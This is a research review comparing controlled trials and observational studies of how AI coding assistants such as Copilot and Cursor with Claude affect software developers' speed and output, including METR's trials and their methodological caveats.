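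GitHub's *copilot demo*, a page for prospective customers, also has the line about coding "up to 55% faster", but the page is undated, so it does not show whether GitHub still advertises the figure. By late 2025 the company was also selling Copilot on grounds other than speed. In *Copilot* (2025), a blog post published shortly before its annual conference, GitHub wrote that other tools might help developers write code faster, "But Copilot helps you ship better software."

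### Is an HTTP server ordinary work?

GitHub's September 2022 post said the researchers had designed their tests around "typical tasks a developer might work through in a given day". Readers questioned this almost at once. In *Linkpost*, Kokotajlo (2022) shared the results on the forum LessWrong and advised against taking them very seriously until many more independent experiments had been done.

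In the comments, Erich Grunewald argued that the result was probably an upper bound on Copilot's benefit. An HTTP server is a clearly defined program with many examples online, and JavaScript is a popular language, so Copilot's model had plenty of relevant training data. Most programmers also spend most days extending, modifying and fixing existing software, which involves more reading and thinking and less typing than writing a new program does.

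Julian Bradshaw replied that Copilot was best at extending code, because it could predict from the rest of the file. When Bradshaw asked it for code from scratch, its suggestions soon diverged from what Bradshaw wanted. Bradshaw added that much of the gain came from very small suggestions, such as the rest of a loop, and that programmers write loops in old projects as well as new ones. Grunewald then restated the objection that Copilot should help more when a job involves more lines of code per hour.

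Bradshaw's point shows that Copilot can help with existing code, but not that it helps as much as it did with the server. The server project's instructions and skeleton code also gave Copilot the kind of context Bradshaw valued, whereas in a large project the 2022 tool received very little of the code. Grunewald's objection is therefore stronger, although in 2022 it was still a prediction.

Becker and colleagues, whose own trial used real work, made similar criticisms in 2025. They called the server task unrepresentative of most software development and thought it probably resembled a lot of the model's training data, which could give AI an unfair advantage over people.

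### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran the trial at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When AI was forbidden, they could not use any generative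 AI, including Copilot's completions, but could still use search engines.

METR randomly assigned tasks, rather than developers, to the two conditions, so each developer worked under both. This removes much of the variation between individuals that made the Copilot experiment's confidence interval so wide.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means about 16% less output per hour. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this.

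Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also described the trial to economists, who predicted a 39% saving, and to machine learning experts, who predicted 38%.

Screen recordings suggest where the extra time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They were also idle slightly more. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

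That rate can't be compared directly with the 27% in GitHub's survey, because an agent can rewrite several files at once. But METR's developers accepted a substantial share of the AI's output and still worked more slowly, which is another reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of productivity.

The trial has weaknesses too. It included only 16 developers, who reported their own working times, and the lower end of the confidence interval is a slowdown of only 2%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result, including flaws in their own design, and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

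### Why both results can be right

The two trials differed in almost every respect:

| | Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Becker and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelancers from Upwork | 16 experienced open-source developers |
| Task | One simplified HTTP server | 246 real jobs, averaging two hours |
| Codebase | New, with some skeleton code | The developers' own large, mature projects |
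| Tool | Copilot's completions | Any AI tool, mostly Cursor Pro with Claude |
| Pay | Up to $160, less for slower work | $150 an hour |
| Finished when | The code passed twelve visible tests | The developer was satisfied and had dealt with any review |
| Result | 55.8% less time | 19% more time |
| Developers' own estimate | 35% speed-up | 20% less time |

The freelancers were new to the server project, but the instructions and tests specified everything the program had to do. METR's developers often knew where a change belonged and what reviewers would object to. The AI lacked this context, so its help was less useful to them and they had more to correct.

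Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result. They say it is consistent with AI greatly speeding up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code. The HTTP server in the Copilot experiment was a small new project.

The trials differed in their developers, pay, codebases and standards for finished work, so they do not show which difference mattered most. A weaker tool cannot explain METR's result, because its developers slowed down despite having much more capable AI than the 2022 Copilot. Within METR's trial, developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better, which supports the explanation based on familiarity, though Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

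Copilot users saved a lot of time but underestimated how much, while METR's developers believed they had saved time when they had lost it. Because these errors go in opposite directions, a simple correction, such as halving whatever developers report, would not work for both.

In both trials, using the tool also seems to have changed people's expectations very little. METR's developers forecast a time saving of 24% and afterwards estimated it at 20%, while the Copilot users' average estimate matched that of people who had only watched a video. Developers in the two trials estimated fairly similar time savings, although AI had more than halved the time taken in the Copilot trial and increased it in METR's.

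### The same tool in three companies

Peng and Demirer also helped analyse the three company trials, which tested the 2022–2023 version of Copilot on developers' normal work. Cui and colleagues combined the results from 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer, and found that those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

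If working hours stayed the same, completing 26% more tasks means spending about 21% less time on each. The server experiment's result, converted to output in the same way, is a rise of 126%. Copilot therefore appears to have helped in ordinary jobs, but far less than the advertising implied.

The interval is wide despite the thousands of participants, partly because many developers who were offered Copilot did not sign up. At Microsoft, only 8.5% had done so after two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the company gave the control group access soon afterwards. The researchers had to estimate the effect on actual users by comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, which adds uncertainty.

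In an earlier draft, Cui and colleagues note that 30% to 40% of the engineers never tried Copilot. The freelancers on Upwork, by contrast, had answered an advertisement that named it, so they may have been keener to use it than the average developer. A company that buys Copilot for all its staff should not expect even the 26% gain from everyone.

Becker and colleagues object to counting pull requests because AI might lead developers to split the same work into more pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that each organisation has its own conventions about how much work a pull request contains, so the size should stay fairly stable. Their other measures are inconclusive. Developers using Copilot made 13.55% more commits (saved sets of changes), but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance. They also compiled their code 38.38% more often, which could mean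 more work or just more checking.

### Writing code and shipping it

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the hardest test of the assumption that time on a task stands for productivity. It uses records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow work from the first lines of code to a release, a packaged version of a program. It compares people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers one year earlier. The first group of adopters, about 14,000 people, subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only completions. Later groups used agents, some of which worked alongside the developer and others on their own.

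The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For the last column, the researchers added together the effects of completions and both kinds of agent.

| Measure | Copilot in 2022 | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | about +30% |

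The 2022 version of Copilot appeared to more than triple output when measured by lines of code, but to raise it by a tenth when measured by releases. An experiment that ends when the code passes its tests measures something closer to lines of code than to releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still have to do. Someone has to check the new code, fit it into the project and decide when to release it, and extra code is of little use until then. In their model, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of this work. They estimate it at 0.25, and a value below 1 means that code and this work mainly complement each other.

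With a value that low, the model implies that even unlimited code has a limited effect. If 1% more code initially raises output at the next stage by 0.5%, unlimited code with no extra human work would raise that output by only 26%.

The study is observational, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to program more. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, made 23% more commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. A bias that large could account for only a small part of the effects they found for agents, but more than half of the 36% they found for the 2022 Copilot.

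They also describe their Copilot estimate as consistent with the company trials. The match is loose on the same measures, since they estimate 36% more commits, compared with 13.55% in the company trials, and 11% more pull requests, compared with 26%. The company estimates are so uncertain that neither comparison is strong evidence.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

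### METR's later estimates

METR measured the slowdown with the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, it began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published the results the following February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

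METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown the largest savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

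METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Self-reported speedups were much larger. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, equivalent to a 67% time reduction. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI to make quick extras, such as a dashboard for their data, that they would otherwise have skipped.

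METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent recalled that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times, but METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though in a different set of people.

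In November 2026, METR returned to a design much like the Copilot experiment's, with one fixed task and random assignment of people. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed ratio of 1.8. Everyone in this pilot had AI, so the ratio compares the two models but doesn't show how long the work would have taken without either.
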